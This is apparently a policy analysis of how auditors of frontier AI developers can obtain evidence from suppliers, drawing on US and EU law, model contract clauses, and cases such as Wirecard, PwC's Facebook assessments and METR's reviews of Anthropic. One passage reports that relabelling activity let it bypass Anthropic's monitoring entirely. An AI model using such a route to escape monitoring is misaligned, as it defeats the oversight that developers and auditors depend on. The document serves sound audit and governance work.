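On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

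The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor hired under it has only the access the company grants in the audit contract, and a supplier that did not sign the accord has made no commitment under it. But if a developer announced that it had met the accord's audit commitment while denying its auditor access to an important subsidiary, the Illinois ban on misleading statements might apply.

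### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission examine models itself, but no EU law requires annual safety audits of frontier developers. The Digital Services Act (2022) requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines.

#### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

Article 91 allows the Commission to request documents and other information from the provider (roughly what US laws call the developer) of a general-purpose model. If that information isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. The AI Office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint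 independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these powers. A provider that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Ostrand's private auditor would gain nothing directly from Articles 91 and 92, because they give access only to the regulator. Both articles also apply only to the provider. A subsidiary that modifies a model can itself become a provider, but the Commission's guidelines suggest this ordinarily happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning by Ostrand Government would almost certainly use less.

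Meeting these duties can depend on suppliers. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure". When Ostrand rents its machines, much of that infrastructure belongs to the cloud provider, so Ostrand has to answer for security it can't fully inspect. The Act addresses suppliers more directly in its rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but those rules do not yet apply. Article 25 requires the provider of such a system and the suppliers of its components and services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. No equivalent rule covers companies that supply the maker of a general-purpose model.

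#### The Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for independent external evaluators to test models with systemic risk. Signatories can skip this if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't find any.

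A signatory that decides to go without external evaluators must justify that decision in the model report it sends to the AI Office. This is useful because the regulator learns why outside evidence is missing. Signatories must also give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The public gets at most a summarised version of the model report, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

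These evaluators examine models rather than whole companies. The Code also asks signatories to keep a register of every device and location that stores their unreleased weights. An auditor tracing which outside companies hold copies would naturally start with this register.

#### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act's audit rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they cover an AI developer only through such a service. They are still the best existing model for handling gaps in an audit.

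Under Article 37, the audited company must give the auditor "access to all relevant data and premises" and answer oral or written questions. The company must not hamper the audit or unduly influence it. The audit report must list the third parties the auditor consulted and give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

None of these three corresponds exactly to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. Paragraph 5 deals with missing evidence separately. If the auditor could not audit certain elements, or could not reach an opinion, the report must explain the circumstances and reasons. If Ostrand's auditor could not audit its cloud provider, the report would have to say why, for example that the provider refuses all customers' auditors or that Ostrand never asked it. Auditors have already issued several rounds of reports under the article, so there is evidence of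 how they use the rule.

Publication also works better than in Illinois. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential or sensitive passages from the public version, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and a national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. If Ostrand blacked out the explanation about its cloud provider, the regulators could still read it.

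Article 37 does not require suppliers to admit the auditor. Under Article 67, however, the Commission can demand information about a suspected breach from other businesses that may reasonably know about it, including the auditors. A regulator could therefore follow up on a gap the auditor reported. Illinois could copy the duty to explain gaps and the rule on complete reports without giving auditors new power over suppliers.

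| Law or agreement | Who owes access | Affiliates and suppliers | What the report must say about gaps | Who sees the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, to "all materials reasonably necessary" | Affiliates' revenue counts; no duty on suppliers | Nothing express; must describe the information reviewed | The developer and auditor; the state and public get redacted copies |
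| California SB 813 | Nobody | Auditors must be independent of affiliates | No rule | No rule |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Not bound | Matters in scope but not assessed; material gaps in evidence or access | The company audited |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | The developer, including staff and systems | Count towards the thresholds, if affiliates; not bound to give access | Nothing express | The developer, auditor and Commerce Department |
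| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (proposed) | The developer, including staff and systems | Same as for the annual audit | Any material limitation on scope, access or information | The developer, IVO and Commerce Department; the US attorney general on request |
| White House accord | Nobody, by law | Not bound | No enforceable rule | Whoever the contract allows |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The provider, to the Commission | Not bound, unless they are providers themselves | No rule for private auditors | The Commission |
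| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to external evaluators | Not bound | Why no external evaluator took part | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform or search engine, including premises and answers to questions | No duty to admit auditors; the Commission can question other businesses | What the auditor could not audit, and why | The Commission and a national regulator |

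## Contracts and secure access that reach suppliers

None of these laws requires an independent supplier to give a developer's auditor access. Even an auditor with legal authority over an organisation can struggle to get evidence that a supplier holds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to fulfil data requests. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers, which impeded later audits.

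A developer can avoid this problem by putting matching terms in its contracts with its auditor and its suppliers. It needs both because a contract ordinarily binds only the companies that sign it, so Ostrand AI's promises to its auditor create no duty for its cloud provider.

### Six clauses

#### The right to audit

The basic clause lets Ostrand, "or an auditor it appoints", examine the supplier's records, systems, premises and staff as far as they affect Ostrand's safety claims. Without the quoted words, the supplier could admit Ostrand's employees and turn the auditor away. A right to "receive audit reports" is much weaker, because the supplier could satisfy it by sending a SOC 2 report.

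This right belongs to Ostrand, which might prefer not to use it, so Ostrand's contract with the auditor should require Ostrand to exercise the right whenever the auditor asks. Many legal systems also let outsiders enforce rights that a contract gives them, but suppliers are likely to resist such terms.

Suppliers will accept the clause more readily if every request has to relate to a particular claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes designing evaluations inside developers around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. The contract also needs to give the auditor a way to request further access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that nobody can anticipate every kind of access an evaluator will need. They are writing about access to developers, but the point applies more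 strongly to suppliers, because an auditor knows even less about their systems beforehand.

#### Flow-down to subcontractors

A flow-down clause requires a supplier to accept duties that Ostrand owes, such as giving an auditor access, and to put the same duties in its subcontracts. If Ostrand's data contractor gives half its work to a smaller firm, Ostrand has no contract with that firm and can reach it only through the contractor. Their contract should require the contractor to tell Ostrand before subcontracting and to remain liable for the smaller firm's failures.

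If one contract in the chain lacks an audit-access clause, the auditor can't reach any supplier beyond it. The duties should also match what each subcontractor can do. A freelance biologist who writes training examples at home can't host an inspection, but can agree to an interview and let the contractor keep a record of who wrote what.

#### Retention of logs

Suppose an engineer at the cloud provider copies Ostrand's weights in January 2027, and the auditor asks for that year's logs in February 2028. If the provider keeps logs for 90 days, it deleted the evidence in April 2027. A retention period of 18 months would cover the whole audit year and leave time for follow-up questions.

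The clause should name the records it covers. For the cloud provider, these should show each time its staff accessed Ostrand's machines. For the testing contractor, they should include the full record of each test and the network settings it ran under. Anthropic was able to find an April breach in July because someone had kept the test records. The clause should also require the supplier to stop deleting anything relevant once an incident occurs or the auditor asks.

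#### Notice of incidents

The supplier should report an incident within a fixed time of first suspecting a problem, perhaps 72 hours. This should include faults it discovers through other customers. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after Anthropic told it about the misconfiguration, which would have met that deadline. No notice clause would have helped in the preceding months, because Irregular didn't know about the fault.

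The notice should go to the auditor as well as to Ostrand, and the duty should continue after the audit report appears, so that the auditor can correct or withdraw a conclusion.

#### Cooperation with a named auditor

If the contract names the auditor, the supplier can do its security checks before the auditor arrives. The supplier should be able to object to a conflict of interest or a security risk, but not to choose the auditor. As a compromise, Ostrand could name three firms and let the supplier strike out one.

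"Cooperation" should mean something specific, such as answering written questions within ten working days, demonstrating how a system works and making staff available for interviews.

#### The consequence of refusal

Suppliers may not believe a threat to terminate the contract, because both sides would know that Ostrand might need months to move its model to another cloud provider. Smaller penalties that Ostrand can impose without seriously harming itself are more useful.

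Kalkar and colleagues suggest a procedure for companies under evaluation that would also suit suppliers. A company that objects to a request proposes an alternative, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitrator makes a final and binding decision. Ostrand's clause could read:

> If the provider refuses a request, it will give its reason in writing within five working days and offer other evidence on the same point. An arbitrator will settle any dispute within 20 working days. Until the provider supplies the evidence or the arbitrator excuses the provider from doing so, Ostrand may withhold 10% of its fees and need not store new models with the provider. The auditor may publish the refusal and the reason for it.

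The last sentence matters because supplier contracts often contain confidentiality terms. If those terms are broad, an auditor who has to disclaim an opinion on the weights might not be free to tell readers why.

### Old contracts and stronger suppliers

If Ostrand signed a five-year cloud contract in 2025, it can't add these clauses on its own. Its best chance to negotiate is probably when it wants to buy more computing power, because the provider will want the sale. Some contracts also let a party reopen the terms when the law changes, and the Illinois audit requirement might qualify. If neither option works, Ostrand, the auditor and the provider could sign a separate access agreement for a single audit, or Ostrand could pay the provider's auditor to answer a few specific questions.

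If none of this works before the audit starts, the auditor has to treat the provider's silence like any other missing evidence, even though the age of the contract explains it.

Ostrand has more leverage over some parties than others. It can instruct its subsidiary, Ostrand Government. The testing contractor may have only a few customers and can't easily afford to lose one. The cloud provider may have thousands, so a threat to leave would have little effect.

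Developers could strengthen their position by all asking for the same terms. A trade body could publish model clauses, although competitors that negotiate jointly with a supplier should take advice on competition law first. A law requiring every customer in an industry to include the clauses, as the EU has for finance, is more dependable because the supplier can't hold out for a customer willing to sign without them.

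### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Article 30 sets out what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. These requirements are stricter when the supplier supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance.

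| Clause | What DORA requires for critical or important functions |
|---|---|
| Right to audit | Unrestricted access, inspection and audit by the firm, a third party it appoints and its regulator (Article 30(3)(e)) |
| Flow-down | The contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract, and on what conditions (Article 30(2)(a)); a supplementary regulation of 2025 deals with audit rights over subcontractors |
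| Retention of logs | Article 30 sets no period |
| Notice of incidents | Help during an incident (Article 30(2)(f)) and notice of developments that could materially affect the service (Article 30(3)(b)) |
| Cooperation with an auditor | Full cooperation with on-site inspections and audits (Article 30(3)(e)) |
| Consequence of refusal | The firm must be able to end the contract for a significant breach (Article 28(7)), with a transition period to move elsewhere (Article 30(3)(f)) |

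DORA has no exemption for old contracts. It entered into force two years before it applied, which gave firms time to renegotiate. Financial firms must include these terms, so a cloud provider that rejects them gives up important work for EU banks.

The act also allows a firm and its supplier to agree on another way to provide assurance if an audit would affect other clients' rights. Under a supplementary regulation of 2024, firms that share a supplier can organise a pooled audit and either carry it out together or appoint an auditor. A firm may also use the supplier's certificates and audit reports, provided they are up to date and cover the key systems, and provided the firm keeps the right to do its own audit.

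#### Direct oversight

Besides setting rules for contracts, DORA lets the three EU financial supervisory authorities designate suppliers as critical to the whole financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM and SAP.

Each critical supplier has a "lead overseer", one of the three authorities, which can demand information, open investigations and inspect premises (Articles 35 to 39). A supplier that doesn't comply risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer can only recommend changes to the supplier's practices, but national regulators can require financial firms to stop using the supplier as a last resort (Article 42). Outside the EU, the overseer can inspect a site only if the supplier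 consents and the local authorities don't object (Article 36), which would be a serious limit for AI models stored in the United States.

#### What an AI version would need

DORA makes it hard for the largest cloud providers to argue that customer audits are unworkable. But it gives Ostrand's auditor no rights. It also mainly protects financial services against disruption, so an inspector could find that a data centre would survive a flood and a cyberattack without asking which engineers can copy a customer's model.

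An equivalent for AI would have to differ in several ways:

- It would define critical functions by their effect on safety. Storing or running a frontier model's weights, producing its training data and testing it for dangerous capabilities before release are the clearest candidates.
- It would set a minimum retention period for logs.
- It would choose suppliers for direct oversight by what they hold. DORA's test is largely about how much of the financial sector depends on a supplier, whereas a cloud provider with a single frontier developer as a customer could still lose that developer's weights.
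- It would let the developer's auditor see the relevant findings of any pooled audit or government inspection.

It could borrow two other features of DORA almost unchanged. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, and a similar register would give an AI auditor a starting list of suppliers. DORA also gave firms two years' notice, which is sensible because a developer can't renegotiate every contract in a month.

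### How much supplier access each assurance level needs

A developer doesn't need all of these rights for every audit. The first three columns of the table below summarise the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, who describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They designed the levels around developers, and the last column applies the same logic to suppliers.

| Level | Access to the developer | Rough cost | What suppliers have to provide |
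|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with safety filters on or off; written statements; a list of key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Usually nothing; the auditor relies on the developer's statements about them |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; some training data; safety documents and past incidents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Direct evidence on each claim that depends on them |
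| AAL-3 | All models, including their weights; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Continuing access to the systems they run for the developer |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections; destructive tests on samples of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entry to their buildings, and chips to take apart |

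Auditors need evidence from suppliers starting at AAL-2, where the developer's word is no longer enough. Supplier records can also help check the developer. For instance, the cloud provider's invoices would show whether Ostrand used far more computing power than its own records account for.

If Ostrand rents its machines, an AAL-4 audit would require the cloud provider to let the auditor destroy chips that the provider owns.

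Supplier contracts are still needed when evaluators are "embedded", meaning that they work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting embedded evaluators in September 2026. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments. But Ostrand's staff can't see which of the cloud provider's engineers have logged in, so an evaluator with the same access couldn't either.

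Examining suppliers could add substantially to the price. Suppose a visit to one supplier costs $150,000. (This and the following figures are invented.) Visiting Ostrand's three suppliers would add $450,000 to an audit costing $1 million. If 20 developers each sent an auditor to the same cloud provider, they would spend $3 million between them. A pooled audit might cost $600,000 for the common systems and $20,000 per developer for checks on its own account:

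$600,000 + (20 × $20,000) = $1 million, or $50,000 each

The saving depends on finding 20 developers. With only three, each would pay $220,000, more than the cost of a separate visit.

### AEF-1 and the terms of an evaluation

A company that agrees to admit outside evaluators must still settle who they are, what they can see and what they can publish. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these evaluators have a weak position in negotiations because no uniform rules exist.

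In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It covers access, independence and transparency. Transluce, the non-profit research group that founded and chairs the Forum, lists AEF-1 on its *Governance* page.

The AI Evaluator Forum argues in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that embedded evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose any conflicts of interest. The Forum also says frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on the findings. Evaluators should also disclose the kind of access they had and the wider terms of the evaluation, so a reader could learn that a supplier had been off limits.

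Critics doubt that AEF-1 guarantees much independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that AEF-1 requires disclosure when a competitor owns the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it, and that it can't stop a company from using the promise of future access to influence a current evaluation.

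That last criticism applies especially to suppliers. An auditor who offends a large cloud provider could lose access to evidence about every developer that rents from it, whereas an evaluator who offends one developer may lose only that client. This is another reason to limit the supplier's grounds for rejecting a named auditor. The rule against other significant business should also cover business with suppliers, because an accounting firm that earns a large fee from a cloud provider has a reason to be lenient with it.

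#### Who controls publication

Developers have contested the publication term more openly than any other. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over full reports, and that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

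Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information and have the evaluator state whether the redactions are material to the conclusions. When the report also covers a supplier, the supplier will want the same right. Ostrand's contract could give the cloud provider ten working days to check only the passages about itself for factual errors and genuine secrets. The provider should not be able to remove a statement that it refused a request.

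### Answering a supplier's objections

Suppliers have real reasons to limit what an auditor sees, and developers raise similar ones. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, accepts that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests exactly, because the work relies on infrastructure that a company can't share securely. Auditors can work around most of these objections, but each workaround means the audit provides somewhat less assurance.

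#### Other customers' data

A cloud provider's logs may cover thousands of customers. The provider can give the auditor just Ostrand's entries, but the auditor then has to trust the provider's filter. While working inside Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a flaw in a similar filter. Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from one of its products, Claude Code, and changing a single setting relabelled the activity so that it bypassed monitoring entirely. The provider's filter could similarly omit an engineer's access if the system recorded it under the shared machine's name instead of Ostrand's.

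The auditor can test the filter. The provider's engineers could access Ostrand's machines 20 times while the auditor watches, and the auditor could then look for those entries in the extract. If the filter drops 10% of entries at random, the chance that all 20 appear is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12, or 12%

so the test would probably expose the fault. If the filter drops only 1%, the chance that all 20 appear is 82%, and the auditor would probably miss it. The tests should cover every route an engineer could take, because a faulty filter is more likely to lose one kind of access than to lose entries at random.

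Another method is for several developers to share one auditor, who sees the full logs, can check that nothing is missing, and reports to each developer only on its own account. The main drawback is that a mistake by the auditor affects every developer at once. Developers may also object to sharing an auditor. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A shared auditor should therefore see records of who accessed the machines, but not the developers' models or research.

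#### Trade secrets

With a restricted team, Ostrand might have avoided the qualified opinion on its biological tests, because the testing contractor withheld two sets of logs only to protect questions it uses for other customers. Brundage and colleagues point to "clean teams" in company mergers, small groups that may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Two biologists could read the withheld logs at the contractor's office under a confidentiality agreement and tell the lead auditor whether any answer amounted to expert help.

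Ostrand should not see the questions, since it could train its model to do well on them. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that when an evaluation uses information from two companies, each company should receive the findings relevant to it but not the other's secrets.

The drawback is that the lead auditor signs an opinion based partly on logs that nobody else on the team has read. The two biologists should score the answers separately before discussing them, but they could still both miss the same problem.

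Software can narrow access further by running the auditor's analysis on the secret data and releasing only the result. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure hardware for this purpose, though only on small systems that were not in production. An auditor who works this way is unlikely to notice anything they didn't think to ask about.

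#### Security

An auditor with access to a data centre is one more person who could leak its secrets or have a laptop stolen. A cloud provider can reduce this risk by letting the auditor read records only on site, on the provider's computers, with an escort and without taking copies. The auditor needs to see only the records of who can reach Ostrand's weights, not the weights themselves.

On-site review slows the work and makes it harder for anyone else to check. The escort also learns what interests the auditor. Charnock and colleagues warn that overly strict controls can prevent evaluators from following up on something unexpected.

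Working on site also doesn't guarantee useful access. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, they planned for two days and needed six. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A supplier's contract should therefore specify which systems the auditor can query on site and allow a return visit while the logs still exist.

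## What past audits and reviews said about the parties they did not examine

Even when a developer has good contracts, its auditor will sometimes finish without seeing evidence held by another company, and must decide how to report the gap. Auditors of Wirecard and Facebook faced that choice well before frontier AI developers hired outside evaluators, and METR faced it at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

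### Wirecard's partners

EY audited the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, every year and gave unqualified opinions up to and including the 2018 accounts. After the *Financial Times* published whistleblowers' allegations of accounting fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to run a special investigation, which took six months. According to Ravlic's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation*, this forensic engagement went into more detail than an annual audit. It covered cash advances to merchants, operations in Singapore and India, and the business that ran through outside partners.

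The most important parties were the partners that supposedly processed card payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence. Wirecard recorded income from this arrangement, and three of the partners contributed a majority of its operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG's Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*. PYMNTS reports that the business KPMG could not verify made up half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its operating profit. Trustees were supposed to hold some of the money in escrow accounts, and KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) has a separate section on how Wirecard accounted for those accounts.

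KPMG wanted transaction data and original bank records, but the partners did not cooperate. Wirecard itself supplied some documents months late and others not at all, and it repeatedly postponed interviews, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. The company blamed the pandemic for the late documents and said the data was "primarily in the control of third parties". Nearly everything KPMG received was an electronic copy, so KPMG could not check that it was genuine. KPMG also asked management to declare that the information was complete but, Smith reported, did not get a final declaration.

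Wirecard could argue that the partners' silence was beyond its control, but not that the missing declaration was. The declaration would have counted as evidence under ISAE 3000.

KPMG wrote that it was "not sufficiently able to forensically trace the existence of the transaction volumes", as quoted in NZ Herald's *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. It attributed this to a lack of cooperation from Wirecard's partners and said it might have reached a different result with more documents.

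Wirecard published its own account first, announcing in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that "incriminating evidence for the public allegations of balance sheet forgery has not been identified". This was compatible with what KPMG had written, because an investigator can truthfully report finding no evidence of forgery without having seen the bank records.

Wirecard went further five days later, claiming in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the partner revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit. As support, it listed contracts, invoices, accounts, and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees. All of these could be false if the partners or trustees were dishonest, which was the possibility KPMG had been hired to investigate.

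In June 2020 EY told Wirecard that it could not get enough evidence that €1.9 billion in the escrow accounts existed. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. PYMNTS writes that the partner business "turned out to be a sham". The *Financial Times* reported that EY had relied for several years on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

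EY's opinions up to 2018 did not indicate that the evidence for the partner business was weak. EY also objected to the KPMG investigation, warning Wirecard that KPMG's findings lacked context about the partners and could mislead people. KPMG's wording conveyed the limits of its work to readers much better. Despite Wirecard's announcement, the NZ Herald, Accounting Today and FinTech Futures all led with what KPMG had been unable to check.

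The case also shows a weakness in using paperwork as a substitute for direct access. In the invented example of the data contractor, Ostrand's auditor gave a clean opinion after comparing the contractor's invoices with Ostrand's payments. This comparison is useful only if the contractor is a real and independent business. An auditor who relies on an outsider's paperwork should first confirm that the outsider does the work it bills for, and should get important confirmations directly from the bank or data centre that holds the asset.

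### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to have an outsider assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC.

The outside parties in this case were the developers of apps that ran on Facebook. One of them, an academic, used a personality quiz app to collect data about the people who installed it and their friends, and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook data from 2014 to 2016, affecting 87 million users, according to *FOIA Cases*, from the watchdog group Electronic Privacy Information Center. This overlapped with the periods covered by two of PwC's assessments, the two years to February 2015 and the two years to February 2017.

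The FTC's order against Facebook did not exclude app developers. EPIC notes that it barred Facebook from misrepresenting the extent to which it made data accessible to third parties, or the steps it took to verify the protections those parties provided.

In a redacted copy of its 2017 assessment, PwC (2018) lists its procedures as inquiry, observation, and inspection or examination, meaning that it asked Facebook's staff questions, watched controls in use and read records. PwC described its procedures the same way in its previous assessment. An assessor can do all of this without leaving the client's offices or speaking to any app developers.

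PwC concluded in its 2017 assessment that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' privacy. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the whole sentence, which ends "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". That phrase limits the conclusion considerably, because PwC was measuring Facebook against a programme that Facebook itself had described. If the description contained a weak control over app developers, or none, PwC could find the programme effective even though it did little or nothing to restrain them.

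The Daily Herald reported that heavy redactions in the published copy of PwC's 54-page document obscured what PwC had studied. Outsiders could not tell whether PwC had examined app developers and found nothing, or had not examined them.

Some of the evidence was inside Facebook. The company learned of the breach in late 2015, during the period of the second assessment, but MIT Technology Review noted that nobody outside knew whether it had told PwC. If it had, the clean conclusion is hard to explain; otherwise, PwC's questions to staff failed to uncover the most important privacy matter of the period. Either way, PwC would have had a good chance of finding the problem without access to Cambridge Analytica if it had read Facebook's own correspondence with app developers.

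The assessment became public only because EPIC requested it under freedom of information law. EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted version that spring, after the scandal broke, and the FTC opened an investigation.

#### The 2019 order

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter FTC order. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, without relying primarily on management's assertions. The order also forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

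Under the 2019 order, an assessor could not base a finding primarily on what Facebook's managers said, but could still use it as a starting point. For example, if managers stated that 500 app developers had deleted some data, the assessor might pick 50 of the developers, ask Facebook for the record of each deletion, and check whether any of the apps still had access.

However, the order gives the assessor no right to inspect app developers' computers. Instead, it requires Facebook to cut off any developer that does not certify its compliance with Facebook's rules. Such certifications can be unreliable. After Facebook learned about Cambridge Analytica, it asked the consultancy to certify that it had deleted the data, and newspapers later reported that copies had survived.

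An AI version of this rule would have the most effect at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, where an auditor could no longer write that Ostrand's cloud provider guards the weights just because Ostrand's managers believe it does.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports assessing whether its own models could cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews particular sections of them. These reviews are not audits of the whole company. METR does not use the four kinds of opinion from financial auditing, so readers have to rely on the wording of each review to learn what METR could not establish.

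The latest is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. The section it reviews is about the risk that AI models speed up research so much that harmful new capabilities arrive before anyone is ready for them.

#### What METR saw and what readers saw

METR read a private version of the August 2026 Risk Report and a large amount of other confidential material. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and time with researchers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself and was not given access to them.

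Suppliers matter less here than they did at Wirecard, because the question was how fast Anthropic's own research was moving, but they are still relevant. Brinsa writes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation for the speed-up. Invoices from the cloud companies that rent computing power to Anthropic could help confirm that.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

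That criticism depended on seeing the private version, because the public text alone would have given a reviewer no reason to object. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

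On the same day, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states in the opening paragraph that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

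Unlike missing evidence, the redactions did not limit the scope of METR's review, because METR had seen the redacted material. It therefore did not need to weaken its conclusion on their account. Its readers had not seen the material, and METR acknowledged that they would be relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The study's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range reflects METR's uncertainty after seeing the confidential evidence, so it would be the same if Anthropic had redacted nothing.

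Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

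His second reason is serious, since publication could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors and the public. A regulator could read the full version without passing it on, as regulators already do with the audits of large platforms in the EU. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a commercial interest in how the findings looked.

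#### Two earlier reviews

METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report over about seven weeks that spring. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. METR based its view partly on outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field.

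Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, they would all have picked that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

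Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" thought the model met the threshold. Five people had at first given a different answer, and Anthropic followed up with them, but one never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted that missing answer as a no. An auditor would make the same error on a larger scale by treating a cloud provider's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR graded the reasoning and the presentation of evidence separately from whether it agreed with the claim. Readers could easily see that METR accepted the conclusion but faulted the argument, which a single opinion, clean or qualified, would not have shown. METR also said that it had not reviewed two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and that it lacked the expertise to investigate whether AI research was a good early indicator for those fields.

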